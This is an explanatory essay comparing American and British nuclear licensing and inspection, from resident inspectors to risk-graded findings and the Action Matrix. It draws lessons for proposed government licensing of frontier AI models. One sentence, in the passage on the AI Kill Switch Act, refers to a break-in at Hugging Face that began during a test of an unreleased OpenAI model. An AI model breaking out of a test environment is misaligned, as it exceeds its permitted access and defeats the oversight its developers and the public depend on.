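In September 2025 the British and American governments announced the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, which lets each country's regulator use the other's review of a reactor design in its own assessment. The British government said this could cut licensing time from three or four years to about two.

The governments could propose this because the NRC and ONR need some of the same information. Both need to know how hot the fuel gets when a pipe breaks, whether the steel will crack and what happens if a pump fails, and the calculations and test results are the same in either country. Each regulator still makes its own decision. ONR must also ask whether the company could reasonably do more to reduce the risk, which an American review does not have to consider.

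The AP1000, the design used at Vogtle, shows how much British review can remain after the NRC certifies a reactor. The NRC first certified it in 2006 and approved a revised version in 2011. By then British regulators had been assessing it for about four years and still had 51 issues for its designer, Westinghouse, to resolve. Westinghouse suspended the work until it had a British customer, which accounts for much of the delay before the design passed in March 2017. The new arrangement will save time only if ONR is willing to drop some of the questions it asks about designs the NRC has already certified.

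### Where AI proposals put the gate

Several people have proposed giving governments a similar power over frontier AI models. The proposals differ mainly in the event that would require permission.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes one of the most detailed schemes, based on aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each type of aircraft before it can enter service. A developer would need a "Training Authorization" before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would have to give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training, and show the regulator its safety and security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it had met them all.

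The list of requirements would serve much the same purpose as Vogtle's 398 checks. But Southern knew what it had to show before it started building, and engineers broadly agree on what a pump test proves. *Certified Safe* names the lack of reliable experiments as one of the main obstacles to its own scheme, along with the risk that a developer might start using a model internally without permission.

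Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing similar permission requirements more gradually. At first, developers would only notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, much like the safety case for a nuclear plant, and eventually regulators could refuse permission. If the regulator was not satisfied with a finished model, it could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before release. To make companies take part, governments could give access to the most advanced chips only to those that accepted oversight. Of the AI schemes, this is the closest to British practice, because the developer makes the safety argument and the regulator can send it back.

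Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June for what governments should require of AI developers, including a range of options for blocking or deterring unsafe models. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would test their models for four catastrophic risks, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. Under the main option, a government agency would look for any of four violations:

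- The developer did not complete or publish the required reports.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

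Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer could go ahead unless an agency found a violation. The agency's power would therefore be more like a British direction, or an NRC order to a running plant, than a licence. One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk, which is the kind of judgement ONR's permissions depend on. This restriction would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but it would leave the agency unable to act if it spotted a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed.

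Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes something stricter in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay that accompanied the framework. He takes the FAA as his model and wants governments to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards. An airline can't put an uncertified type of aircraft into service and wait for the FAA to object. But his list of proposals asks only for a power to "block or deter" deployment after a third party's assessment, which would fit either a requirement for prior approval or a power to object.

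Section 50.59 has a rough equivalent in Anthropic's framework. A developer would have to publish new safety documentation when it released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four risk areas, or that had materially weaker safeguards. Any AI licensing scheme would need a test like this, because developers update their models often. The test would be harder to apply than the nuclear version, which compares each change with accidents that the plant's engineers have already analysed in detail.

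Bills in Congress tie their restrictions to other events. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A pair of bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would forbid the training of advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

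Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in that the bill's sponsors were responding to began during a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

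A proposal also has to settle what happens if the regulator runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework built on a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. The evaluators could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the requirement's effect would depend on the agency's staffing. President Trump's order of May 2025 requires the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but a company still has no licence if the NRC misses that deadline. Nuclear companies therefore have a strong reason to want a well-staffed regulator, whereas a developer in a hurry would do better with an understaffed one under the AI framework.

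No law requires any of the gates. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard, and the accord that technology executives signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that they will face a difficult fight.

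### Did licensing stop American reactors?

In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, named the NRC, the FAA and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission as precedents for an AI regulator. In September he called for new models to be certified, Semafor reported. He then announced a bill that would ban AI systems capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

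One objection is that the United States almost stopped building reactors under the NRC. The NRC opened in 1975, and before Vogtle, no American company finished a reactor it had ordered after 1973. If an AI agency had the same effect, the country would lose most of AI's benefits or leave them to its competitors.

The timing doesn't show whether regulation was the cause, because growth in electricity demand also slowed sharply after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance. Regulation did add to the cost. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC imposed new requirements on plants that were half built, and some took more than a decade to finish. After a dispute over permission to run it, the Shoreham plant never entered commercial service, and the company's customers paid most of the cost through higher electricity rates.

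More recent experience gives less support to the objection. The NRC took just under four years to license Vogtle 3, and the company then needed ten and a half years to build it and pass the required checks. Much of the delay came from an unfinished design, badly made components and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse in 2017. The licence amendments took effort too, so licensing and construction can't be separated completely. But between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licences to build and operate 14 reactors, and companies have finished only two. They abandoned two more in South Carolina in 2017, after spending about $9 billion, and never started building the other ten. Cheap natural gas, weak demand and the likely cost of construction put off most of the companies.

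Hinkley Point C gives similar evidence. The company building it got a site licence in 2012, then waited nearly four years for a final agreement with the government on the price of its electricity. But EDF blames regulation for part of the plant's rising cost, and says it made 7,000 substantial design changes to satisfy British requirements. If that is right, regulation added to the cost more through the changes it required than through the wait for permission.

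Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, rejects the view that regulation explains the high price of new reactors, according to ExchangeMonitor (2026). Some supporters of nuclear power also defend the agency. Mark Nelson, of the consultancy Radiant Energy, argued in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s overhaul of Nuclear Regulatory Commission spurs fears of more delays* that the NRC gives companies legal protection against opponents who want to delay projects in court. The narrow hearing rules for a combined licence support his argument. AI developers might want a licence for the same reason, although Anthropic's framework says compliance should not protect a company from liability.

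The objection is strongest for small companies with new designs. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its design and application for NRC certification. An established utility can pay such a bill more easily than a start-up. The companies that build frontier AI models already spend billions, so the cost of applying would matter less to them, but the time would matter much more. A four-year review is a large but bearable part of a reactor's life, whereas AI developers now release new models every few months. An AI regulator that worked at the NRC's pace would amount to a ban, even though that pace was not the main thing that stopped reactors.

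Supporters of resident inspectors can avoid much of this argument, because inspection doesn't depend on licensing. Congress could give inspectors a legal right to enter an AI company, see its systems and question its staff without giving anyone the power to approve models. One draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would license auditors rather than models, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Khanna's planned bill combines inspection with licensing. It would place independent auditors, who would report to a new federal agency, inside every frontier developer, and create criminal penalties for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*.

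A law that created AI inspectors without licences would have to supply the access, standards and penalties some other way. A nuclear licence obliges the company to let inspectors in and contains many of the limits they check. The risk of losing the licence also gives the company a reason to comply.

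## What inspectors based at a plant do, and what visiting inspectors do

ONR relies on visits, while the NRC uses both resident and visiting inspectors. The resident inspectors stay at a plant all year, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine subjects such as engineering and security.

### How the NRC came to post inspectors at plants

In the early 1970s all American inspectors travelled to plants from five regional offices and spent about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report from GAO, Congress's audit agency. They spent the rest in the office, preparing inspections and evaluating the results. NRC staff later told the commissioners that inspectors with so little time on site had to put considerable trust in the company's records.

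The Atomic Energy Commission began a trial in June 1974, a few months before Congress abolished the agency. Two inspectors moved close to the plants they inspected, and each covered two sites. The trial ended in October 1976, and the staff who evaluated it concluded that resident inspectors would use their time better and know more about conditions at the plant. The NRC's commissioners approved a permanent programme in 1977, and the NRC began sending residents to 20 sites the next year.

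The programme was already running when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979. The accident initially slowed it, and the NRC had 40 residents in place by the end of that September instead of the planned 49, partly because it had sent people to deal with the accident. The programme then expanded quickly. By 1981 every operating site had a resident, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

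The NRC also began to require at least two resident inspectors at each site, partly because an inspector working alone among plant staff might lose objectivity. It thought the best protection against this was a colleague in the same office.

The NRC counted about 150 resident inspectors in December 2022, including some at nuclear fuel factories and reactors under construction. Many had served in the Navy's nuclear programme or worked in the industry, and others came straight from college. After training, candidates go before a board of at least three examiners. Once qualified, they take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor they inspect.

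### The right to walk in

The legal basis for resident inspectors is section 50.70 of the NRC's rules, which requires a company to let the NRC inspect its premises, records and activities, and to give the inspectors rent-free office space. The version of the rule on FindLaw suggests 250 square feet, or about 23 square metres, for a site with one reactor. The company supplies heating, light and cleaning, and the NRC brings its own furniture and communications equipment. Nobody outside the office should be able to see or hear what happens inside, which matters when a plant employee comes to report a safety problem.

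The company must then give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors still have to identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety, but they don't need an appointment. In 1979 an inspector questioned whether procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin complied with this rule. The NRC's position was that inspectors must be able to enter immediately without an escort, except in certain areas.

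Another paragraph of section 50.70 forbids the company's employees and contractors from announcing an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Without this rule, a guard at the gate could phone ahead and a maintenance crew could tidy up before the inspector reached them.

Charnock and colleagues cite section 50.70 as a precedent for evaluators working on site at AI companies, and their phrase "employee-like access" is close to the section's wording. But besides resident inspectors, the NRC's access rule covers other inspectors whom the regional office names as likely to inspect the plant. A government could therefore give visiting inspectors the same right to enter an AI company unannounced, without posting anyone there permanently.

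### A working day

On a weekday, a resident inspector might arrive early and read the operators' log from the night before and the list of equipment that is out of service. The NRC's 2004 guidance called for inspectors to review these records several times a week, checking that the log matched what they saw in the control room and that the plant was staying within its technical specifications.

She then goes to the control room. She looks over the boards for the main safety systems, checking for a pump or valve in an unexpected position, and asks the operators about anything she doesn't understand. NRC guidance describes this as a general look, not a detailed check. It is meant to keep her up to date and help her decide what to inspect more closely.

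She then attends the morning meeting, where the plant's managers go through equipment problems and the day's work. She listens but takes no part in the decisions. She learns that staff will test one of the generators at ten o'clock and that a crew plans to work on a cooling pump in the afternoon. If the pump depends on the other generator for backup power, she will want to know whether anyone has assessed the risk of losing both at once.

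After the meeting, the inspector reads the plant's list of problems. Every American plant has a "corrective action programme", in which employees report anything from a dripping valve to a failed pump, and a typical plant records thousands of reports a year. She looks for problems that the company has treated as less serious than they are, and for repairs that did not last.

Then the resident inspector walks through some of the rooms that hold safety equipment. She might find oil under a pump, a fire door propped open, or scaffolding resting against a pipe that has to survive an earthquake. Plant employees sometimes stop her to talk, and resident inspectors also ask them whether they have any safety concerns.

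At ten she watches the generator test. This kind of generator typically has to start and reach full speed and voltage in about ten seconds. She checks the result against the limits in the test procedure. She also checks whether staff specially warm up or lubricate the machine beforehand, because then the test won't show whether it would start in a real emergency. If the generator fails, the 72-hour repair limit applies, and she can check that the company has started counting from the right time.

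Much of the inspectors' daily work leaves no public record, because the NRC's 2025 guidance doesn't require inspection reports to cover routine rounds. Under the same guidance, an inspector who expects to spend more than about half an hour on a single issue should switch to a formal inspection procedure. Leaving the rounds out of reports spares inspectors a lot of paperwork but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much the rounds achieve.

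Residents also work some nights and weekends, when fewer managers are on site. If the reactor shuts down unexpectedly at three in the morning, the company notifies the NRC, and a resident who lives nearby can reach the control room long before anyone from the regional office. She watches the instruments and tells her NRC managers what she sees, so the agency has its own account of the event. NRC guidance covers how inspectors should behave in the control room during an event, so that they don't interfere with the plant's response.

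### What a resident may not do

A resident inspector may not operate equipment, tell the operators which valve to open, or approve the company's decisions. If she approved them, the company could answer a later complaint by saying that the NRC's own inspector had agreed, and she would be inspecting decisions she had helped to make.

A resident inspector cannot order a shutdown on her own authority. She can tell the shift manager that she thinks the plant is breaking its licence, and the shift manager can shut the reactor down. If the company disagrees with her, senior NRC officials can decide whether to issue an order. The company has good reason to take her questions seriously before the matter reaches them.

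The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* sets out how concerns pass up through managers. Each site has a senior resident inspector, who briefs a line manager at the regional office. The line manager should talk to the resident inspectors several times a week and must tell more senior managers about significant problems. The regional administrator, who heads the regional office, passes significant issues to NRC headquarters.

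Suppose the generator starts more slowly than it should, and the company's engineers say it would still do its job. If the resident asks for their reasoning and is not convinced, she calls her line manager, who can bring in electrical specialists from the regional office or headquarters. Managers oversee the grading of any finding and the decision on enforcement, so one inspector's opinion doesn't automatically become the NRC's position.

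Companies can also complain about regional staff to the regional administrator, and about the administrator to the NRC's executive director. Senior regional managers are supposed to visit each site at least once every two years and ask the company how the NRC's programme is working there. Complaints and feedback from companies could discourage a resident from doing things the company dislikes, though managers have to establish whether a criticism is valid before they act on it.

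Managers must make sure that inspectors do not track minor issues or look for trends in them. This rule protects a company from an inspector who builds a case out of trivial faults. But it also leaves most of the trend analysis to the company, even though an inspector who is at the plant every day is well placed to notice when small things start going wrong more often.

### Keeping residents independent

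A resident inspector shares a workplace with the people she inspects and usually lives near them. The NRC's manual defines objectivity as being free of both partiality and antagonism towards the company. Line managers must assess each inspector's objectivity in the annual performance review, for example by looking at whether the inspector checks the company's information independently and gives a balanced account of the plant.

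The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees. Residents must tell their managers about any earlier relationship with plant staff or contractors. Federal ethics rules bar NRC employees from owning shares in companies on a list the agency keeps. Residents must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, which lets them compare it with their own plant.

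The NRC also limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. From 1997 the limit was seven years. In 2024 the NRC issued guidance that allowed exceptions, some for the efficiency of the programme, while another part of its manual still contained the strict limit. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, warned that the inconsistency could create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC removed the strict limit and kept the version with exceptions.

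In September 2025 the commissioners raised the general limit to ten years because the NRC was still having trouble filling the posts, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025). Christopher Hanson, one of the commissioners who voted for the change, said that making residents move at least every seven years made it harder to recruit and keep them (*Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, 2025). The commissioners also opened the job to more people with degrees in science rather than engineering. Residents who finish a posting can now normally work remotely full time for up to three years, so they don't have to move house immediately.

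There is a reasonable case for longer postings. A new resident needs months to learn a plant's layout, equipment and staff, and each departing resident takes some of that knowledge with them. The NRC's guidance for fuel factories allows about three months for an outgoing resident to hand over to a replacement. Moving residents to keep them objective also has no benefit while a post is empty.

Ten years is a long time for an inspector to keep a professional distance in a small town where the plant is the biggest employer. The NRC's staff concluded that the agency's other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. I am less sure, because most of those safeguards depend on managers noticing gradual changes in inspectors they see in person only a few times a year.

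### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The NRC kept the two-resident minimum through its recent cuts but changed what residents do. In February 2026, its staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* proposed cutting the hours inspectors spend directly on routine inspections by 38 per cent. The commissioners approved the plan in March, and it took effect in July. A site with two reactors had been getting about 2,000 hours a year. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, puts the new figure at more than 1,200 in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, with more for plants that perform badly.

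The NRC dropped five of the residents' inspection procedures, covering flood protection, heat exchangers, the effectiveness of maintenance, plant modifications and the performance data that companies report. It moved the parts it considered most important into other procedures. Residents will use some of the time this frees to help with inspections of engineering, security, emergency planning and operator training, which regional specialists used to do. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) predicts fewer visits from the regional offices as a result.

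Officials said the cuts would not affect on-site inspectors, Nilsen (2026) reported for CNN in *Trump has undermined the agency*. The cuts do not reduce their number, but their work is changing a good deal, and the commissioners ordered extra training to prepare them. Resident inspectors are mostly generalists, so I would worry if having them on site became the reason for sending fewer specialists.

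The staff justified the cuts by the industry's safety record. The number of events each year that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage has fallen by about 60 per cent since 2000. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half the rate of the early 2000s, although they rose slightly towards the end of that period. The staff conceded that they could not calculate how many hours of inspection a plant needs. Plants that performed well with 2,000 hours of inspection may not do as well with 1,200, and the commissioners have reserved the right to add hours back if safety gets significantly worse.

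An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the Fukushima disaster in Japan, where the plant's own inspections had overlooked safety problems.

The NRC may not be able to keep all the posts filled, because it has been losing staff much faster than it hires them. In June 2025 it was under a hiring freeze and had been able to advertise three vacancies, one of them for a senior resident inspector. The NRC also hasn't decided whether the new generation of reactors will have resident inspectors. Its staff applied the two-resident minimum only to today's large water-cooled reactors.

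### The British site inspector

An ONR site inspector works from one of the regulator's offices, in Bootle (near Liverpool), Cheltenham or London, and travels to the site. Visits often last several days. An inspector assigned to a power station spends very roughly a quarter to a third of her working time there, about the same share as American inspectors spent at plants before the NRC introduced resident inspectors. Large or complicated sites, such as Sellafield, have several inspectors.

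Under the Energy Act 2013, a visiting ONR inspector can enter a site at any reasonable time, and at any time if she believes the situation may be dangerous. She can take samples, measurements and photographs, copy documents, order that part of the site be left undisturbed, and require people to answer her questions. She can also serve an improvement notice, which gives the company a deadline for correcting a breach of the law, or a prohibition notice, which stops work that carries a risk of serious injury. An American resident inspector spends more time at the plant but can't issue either notice on her own.

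ONR plans most of its inspections a year ahead. The site inspector and her colleagues list them in an intervention plan, which they share with the company. They can add inspections after an incident or arrive without warning, but the company usually knows when they are coming. A resident inspector in the US also follows a programme, but the company can't easily predict which room she will visit on a given morning.

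Some ONR inspections examine a single safety system in depth. For the backup generators, a team might include the site inspector, an electrical engineer and a specialist in human error. They would compare the safety case with the equipment, read the test results and ask the staff who run it how they were trained. They would also check it against several licence conditions, including those on training, operating rules and maintenance. The team may know far more about generators than an American resident inspector does, but it stays only for days, so it is unlikely to be there when a generator fails a routine test.

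Between inspections, the site inspector stays in touch by phone and email and meets the plant's managers regularly to discuss recent events, overdue repairs and upcoming requests for permission. She also meets the employees' safety representatives and reports to a local committee that includes councillors and residents. She is in regular contact with the company's own internal inspectors too. EDF, for instance, keeps staff at its power stations to challenge the managers on safety. They are the nearest thing a British plant has to a resident inspector, but they work for the company.

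If something goes wrong, the company must tell ONR, and the site inspector may travel to the plant. In a serious emergency, ONR runs its response from a central incident room and sends inspectors to the site. For the first few hours, ONR could depend largely on what the company tells it.

### Why British inspectors visit

Much of ONR's work is judging safety cases, which specialists can do in an office, with colleagues from other fields nearby. A specialist in graphite or earthquakes is also more useful working across several sites than based at one. The site inspector's main job is to know the plant well enough to tell these specialists where to look.

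That explains why ONR needs a strong central staff, but it doesn't rule out residents, since the NRC has both residents and office-based specialists. Expense isn't a decisive objection either. Placing two residents at each of Britain's five operating nuclear power stations would take only ten people, though covering all 37 of ONR's licensed sites would take 74, more than a tenth of its staff.

The stronger argument for visits is that they help keep inspectors independent. An inspector who goes back to an ONR office spends most of her time with other regulators, and she doesn't have to avoid neighbours who work at the plant. The NRC has to protect its inspectors' independence with rules about their social lives, a week each year at another plant and a limit on the length of postings. But ONR inspectors see much less of a plant's ordinary operation, so they have less first-hand knowledge when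 something happens between visits.

| | NRC resident inspector | ONR site inspector |
|---|---|---|
| **Location** | Office at the plant, with at least two inspectors at each operating plant | ONR office, with regular visits to the site |
| **Access** | Same as regular plant employees, and nobody may announce the inspector's presence | Legal right of entry at any reasonable time, or at any time in a possible danger, though most visits are planned |
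| **Tasks** | Daily rounds, watching tests, reading the plant's problem reports, responding to events | Planned inspections, often with specialists, regular meetings and following up incidents |
| **Authority** | Can question and report, but can't run the plant or issue orders | Can require answers and serve improvement or prohibition notices, but can't run the plant |
| **Rotation** | Normally no more than ten years at one plant, with exceptions | ONR normally moves inspectors every few years, but the law sets no limit |
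| **Reporting line** | Senior resident, then managers at the regional office, then headquarters | ONR managers responsible for that group of sites, then the chief nuclear inspector |

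## How inspection findings become consequences

When an NRC inspector finds that a safety pump has failed, the agency works out how much risk the failure added and gives the finding a colour. The colours largely determine how closely the NRC supervises the plant. ONR grades plants too, but its staff rely more on judgement and less on calculation.

The American system, the Reactor Oversight Process, replaced periodic grades in April 2000. In their February 2026 proposals, the NRC's staff recalled that many people had regarded the grades as inconsistent, subjective and opaque. The grades came only every 18 to 24 months, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, so a company could dismiss a bad one as out of date. The NRC now reviews each plant every quarter.

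### What the NRC looks at

The NRC divides plant safety into seven areas, which it calls cornerstones:

- **Initiating events:** preventing the breakdowns that could start an accident.
- **Mitigating systems:** keeping pumps, generators and other safety equipment ready to respond.
- **Barrier integrity:** keeping intact the fuel cladding, the cooling system and the containment building, which hold in radioactive material.
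- **Emergency preparedness:** being ready to protect people if an accident happens.
- **Occupational radiation safety:** limiting the doses that workers receive.
- **Public radiation safety:** preventing releases that could harm people or the environment.
- **Security:** protecting the plant from sabotage and intruders.

Some of the NRC's information about these areas comes from performance indicators, figures that the company compiles and reports every quarter. One is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which is about 80 per cent of a year. The indicator turns from green to white when the figure exceeds three. A reactor that ran for almost the whole year and had four of these shutdowns would score about 3.2.

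The rest comes from inspections. The NRC gives every plant a standard set, called baseline inspections, however good its record, and adds more when a plant has problems.

### From a broken pump to a finding

The inspector has to establish a performance deficiency, the NRC's term for a company's failure to meet a requirement or one of its own standards for a reason it could have foreseen and prevented. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter on grading findings, explains that the deficiency is the company's mistake, such as a poor maintenance procedure that let a pump break, and not the broken pump itself. If the pump broke because of a flaw the company could not reasonably have detected, the failure gets no colour, though the NRC can still deal with it in other ways.

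The inspector then decides whether the deficiency is more than minor. A company must correct minor deficiencies too, but the NRC doesn't grade them. Anything more serious becomes a finding, and the colour grade of most reactor safety findings depends on core damage frequency.

### How engineers estimate core damage frequency

Engineers estimate the yearly chance of core damage by listing the events that could lead to an accident and estimating how often each one happens. For each event, they work out which combinations of failed equipment and human error would leave the fuel without cooling, and how likely each combination is. They multiply the event's frequency by the probability of each combination, then add up the results for all the events.

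Suppose a plant loses power from the grid about 3 times in 100 years. Each of its two backup generators fails to work 3 times in 100, and when both fail, staff are too late to restore power 1 time in 10. If the generators fail independently, the chance of losing all power and not restoring it in time is about 3 in a million a year (0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1). With one generator already out of service, it rises to about 90 in a million. Real studies also allow for a shared cause, such as bad fuel, that could disable both generators at once.

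American engineers can estimate the risk posed by an inspection finding because they have decades of records on how often valves stick and pumps fail to start. The estimates are still uncertain, especially for fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC therefore calls its method "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based", meaning that its staff consider other evidence alongside the estimate.

### A failed pump for 20 days and for 60

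Imagine a plant with a core damage frequency of 0.00002 a year, or 20 in a million. Poor maintenance causes a cooling pump to fail, and while the pump is out the frequency rises to 0.00014, or 140 in a million. The increase is 0.00012 a year. The formula used for generator repair times gives the added risk:

- For 20 days, 0.00012 × 20 ÷ 365 = about 0.0000066, which is White.
- For 60 days, 0.00012 × 60 ÷ 365 = about 0.00002, which is Yellow.

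The thresholds rise in tenfold steps:

| Colour | NRC's description | Added core damage frequency | Time without this pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Green** | Very low significance | Up to 1 in a million a year | Up to about 3 days |
| **White** | Low | Above 1 and up to 10 in a million | About 3 to 30 days |
| **Yellow** | Moderate | Above 10 and up to 100 in a million | About 30 to 304 days |
| **Red** | High | More than 100 in a million | More than about 304 days |

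The NRC uses limits ten times lower for the chance of a large early release, an escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to leave. A fault that weakens the containment building can therefore be given a serious colour even if it doesn't make core damage more likely.

The pump's time out of service runs from when it stopped being able to work, which may be long before anyone noticed, until it is repaired. If nobody knows when it failed, analysts normally count half the time between its last successful test and the discovery of the failure, plus the repair time. A pump that failed a test 36 days after passing one, and then took two days to repair, counts as out of service for 20 days. Companies often dispute this kind of assumption because it can change the finding's colour.

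Many findings don't fit this calculation. The NRC has separate criteria for areas such as emergency planning, radiation doses and security. When a finding's risk is hard to estimate with the NRC's tools, staff can instead consider how many layers of protection remained and how much safety margin the plant lost. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) sets out this qualitative method.

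### Who decides the colour

The inspector normally grades a finding first, and a Green finding usually goes no further. If the finding might be White or worse, a panel of NRC officials decides on a preliminary colour, and the company can respond in writing or at a public conference. The NRC aims to issue the final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem. A company can appeal, but the finding counts against it in the meantime.

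In 2023 the NRC gave a preliminary Yellow to a finding about cracks in a pipe that supplied fuel to a backup generator at the Summer plant in South Carolina. The plant's owner, Dominion Energy, then presented evidence that the generator could still have supplied power for several hours, and the NRC reduced the final colour to White. The conference allows a company to correct a mistake in the NRC's analysis, but it also favours companies that can afford good engineers and have a strong reason to argue.

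### From colours to the Action Matrix

The NRC puts each reactor in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, according to its findings and indicators. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the current version:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Only Green results, or White findings that the company identified itself | Baseline inspections |
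| **2** | Other White results | Inspects how the company explained and corrected the problem |
| **3** | One Yellow result | Inspects more widely, checks for itself how far the problem extends and holds a public meeting |
| **4** | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Carries out a major inspection, examines the plant's safety culture and gets written commitments, and may issue orders |
| **5** | The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the company can or will protect the public | Orders the plant to shut down |

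The 60-day pump failure would put the reactor in column 3. The 20-day failure would put it in column 2 if an NRC inspector found the underlying failing, but leave it in column 1 if the company found it.

A reactor leaves columns 2 to 4 only after the company satisfies the inspectors that it understood the cause of the problem and dealt with it, as well as repairing the equipment. A company with a reactor in column 4 also has to keep the commitments it made to the NRC, even after it has closed every finding. The commissioners expect to meet its managers within about six months.

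The matrix limits the NRC's discretion. The agency's top staff official must approve any response harsher or more lenient than the range set for a column, and must tell the commissioners about it. The NRC can still issue an emergency order whenever it thinks safety requires one.

Few reactors get past the early columns. Five of the 95 that the NRC assessed for 2025 were in column 2 (Davies 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors*). They were Hope Creek in New Jersey, one reactor at the South Texas Project, Summer, and both reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee.

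The NRC doesn't normally fine companies for violations that it grades by colour. The company pays for the extra inspection hours, and its column in the NRC's Action Matrix is public, so investors and state officials can see it. The NRC has a separate enforcement system, which can include fines, for violations that are deliberate, obstruct the regulator or cause actual harm.

### How ONR decides

ONR also uses colours, but they describe what the inspector wants from the company. Green means no formal action is needed, amber means ONR seeks an improvement, and red means it demands one. The inspector chooses the colour by comparing the findings with the company's legal duties, its licence conditions and relevant good practice.

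ONR also assigns each site a level of regulatory attention: routine, enhanced or significantly enhanced. The level depends on both how dangerous the site is and how well the company runs it. Parts of Sellafield have been at the highest level for years, largely because old ponds and silos there hold highly radioactive waste. Even if the company does everything ONR asks, those parts may stay at that level until the ponds and silos are emptied.

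When a company breaks the law, ONR's inspectors use a guide called the Enforcement Management Model. They estimate the gap between the risk the company created and the risk that would have remained if it had complied. The bigger the gap, the stronger the action they consider, and they then adjust for the company's record, its attitude and the public interest. They can give advice, send a formal letter, or serve an improvement or prohibition notice. ONR can also issue a direction under the site licence or prosecute.

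For the failed pump, a British inspector would probably first ask whether the company had broken its own operating rules. She might rate the inspection amber after 20 days and serve an improvement notice after 60, or serve the notice after 20 if the company had ignored an earlier warning about its maintenance. That warning would not change the figure an American analyst calculates to set the colour, although the NRC can follow up repeated problems in other ways.

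ONR's strongest response is prosecution, which it used recently against Sellafield Ltd over the company's computer security. In June 2024 the company pleaded guilty to failing to properly protect sensitive nuclear information on its network between 2019 and 2023. In October 2024 a court fined it £332,500 and ordered it to pay about £53,000 in costs. ONR said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses. It could prosecute without estimating how much the weaknesses had raised the chance of an accident, because the company had broken its legal duties on security. The fine was a weak deterrent because Sellafield Ltd is publicly owned and paid it from public funds.

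ONR can consider factors that a calculation leaves out. But companies and nearby residents will find it harder to predict what ONR will do or to show that it has treated two sites differently.

### Weaknesses of the American method

American grades can be inconsistent too, because a person decides whether a problem is serious enough to count. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2013 that since 2000 the NRC's western region had recorded more than two and a half times as many low-level violations per reactor as its south-eastern region. GAO criticised the NRC for not properly analysing why.

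The NRC gave its inspectors guidance and training in 2015, and differences between the regions narrowed. But it did not repeat the training as new inspectors arrived, and surveys and reviews up to 2023 still raised concerns about inconsistency. Such inconsistency makes Green findings a poor measure of safety trends. The total number of Green findings fell to a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and then rose.

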